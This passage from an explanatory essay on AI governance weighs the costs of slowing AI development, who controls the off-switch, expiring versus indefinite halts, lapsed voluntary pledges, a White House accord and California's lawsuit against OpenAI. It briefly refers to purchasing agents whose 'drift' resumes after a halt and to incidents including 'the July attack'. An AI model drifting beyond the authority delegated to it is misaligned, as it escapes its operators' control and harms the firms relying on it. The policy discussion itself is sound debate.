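Any of these measures could delay the benefits of AI. Amodei writes in the same essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay in medical research can do. Exame reports that a mathematician has already used a research version of Anthropic's model Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. People who oppose a slowdown can reasonably ask how many such discoveries it would postpone.

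Whether to slow AI development depends on how much a delay reduces the risk. Suppose a slowdown means giving up one year's worth of AI's benefits, while a permanent loss of human influence would mean giving up 100 years' worth. The slowdown is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than one percentage point. People who believe a year of safety research would achieve this should support the slowdown, but those who expect less careful developers to take the lead may think it would increase the risk. Nobody has good data on how much a slowdown would change the risk, and the disagreement probably can't be settled without it.

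The measures also give power to whoever applies them. Freedom Bunker reports two criticisms from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but says nothing about how to keep the officials with the off-switch trustworthy. He adds that if the rules cover only companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut out newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has the opposite worry, that the industry will end up regulating itself. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race.

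Some of this danger depends on what happens when nobody acts. If a halt expires after two weeks unless a court extends it, officials can't easily use it to punish a company they dislike. But a company could wait for the halt to expire, and the drift would resume. If the halt lasts until someone proves that lifting it is safe, as Han and Boyle prefer, waiting achieves nothing, but officials have more power. In the purchasing market, a regulator could use both kinds of halt. A ban on giving agents further authority could last until a review, because firms can work without new extensions. An order to switch off agents that already supply shops could expire within days.

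Voluntary measures can lapse, and they leave power with the companies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Outsiders also cannot easily verify the company's latest training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The article accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic mentioned it in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

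The White House accord has similar weaknesses. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company that decided it was too expensive could stop complying. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when it admitted the four evaluators seven weeks later. Supporters can also say that companies were able to sign it at once, while a law might have taken years.

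Amodei accepts that voluntary action is not enough and says only a law can ensure that all companies comply. In the meantime, courts may be able to enforce some duties under existing law. Inc. Russia reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 incidents, including the July attack, and asked a court to order changes in how the company develops and tests its models. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety and says all major developers face such risks. If California wins, OpenAI will have to comply even if its competitors do not. But the state sued four months after the July attack, and a court can order one company to change its tests much more easily than it can tell thousands of purchasing firms how much to delegate.
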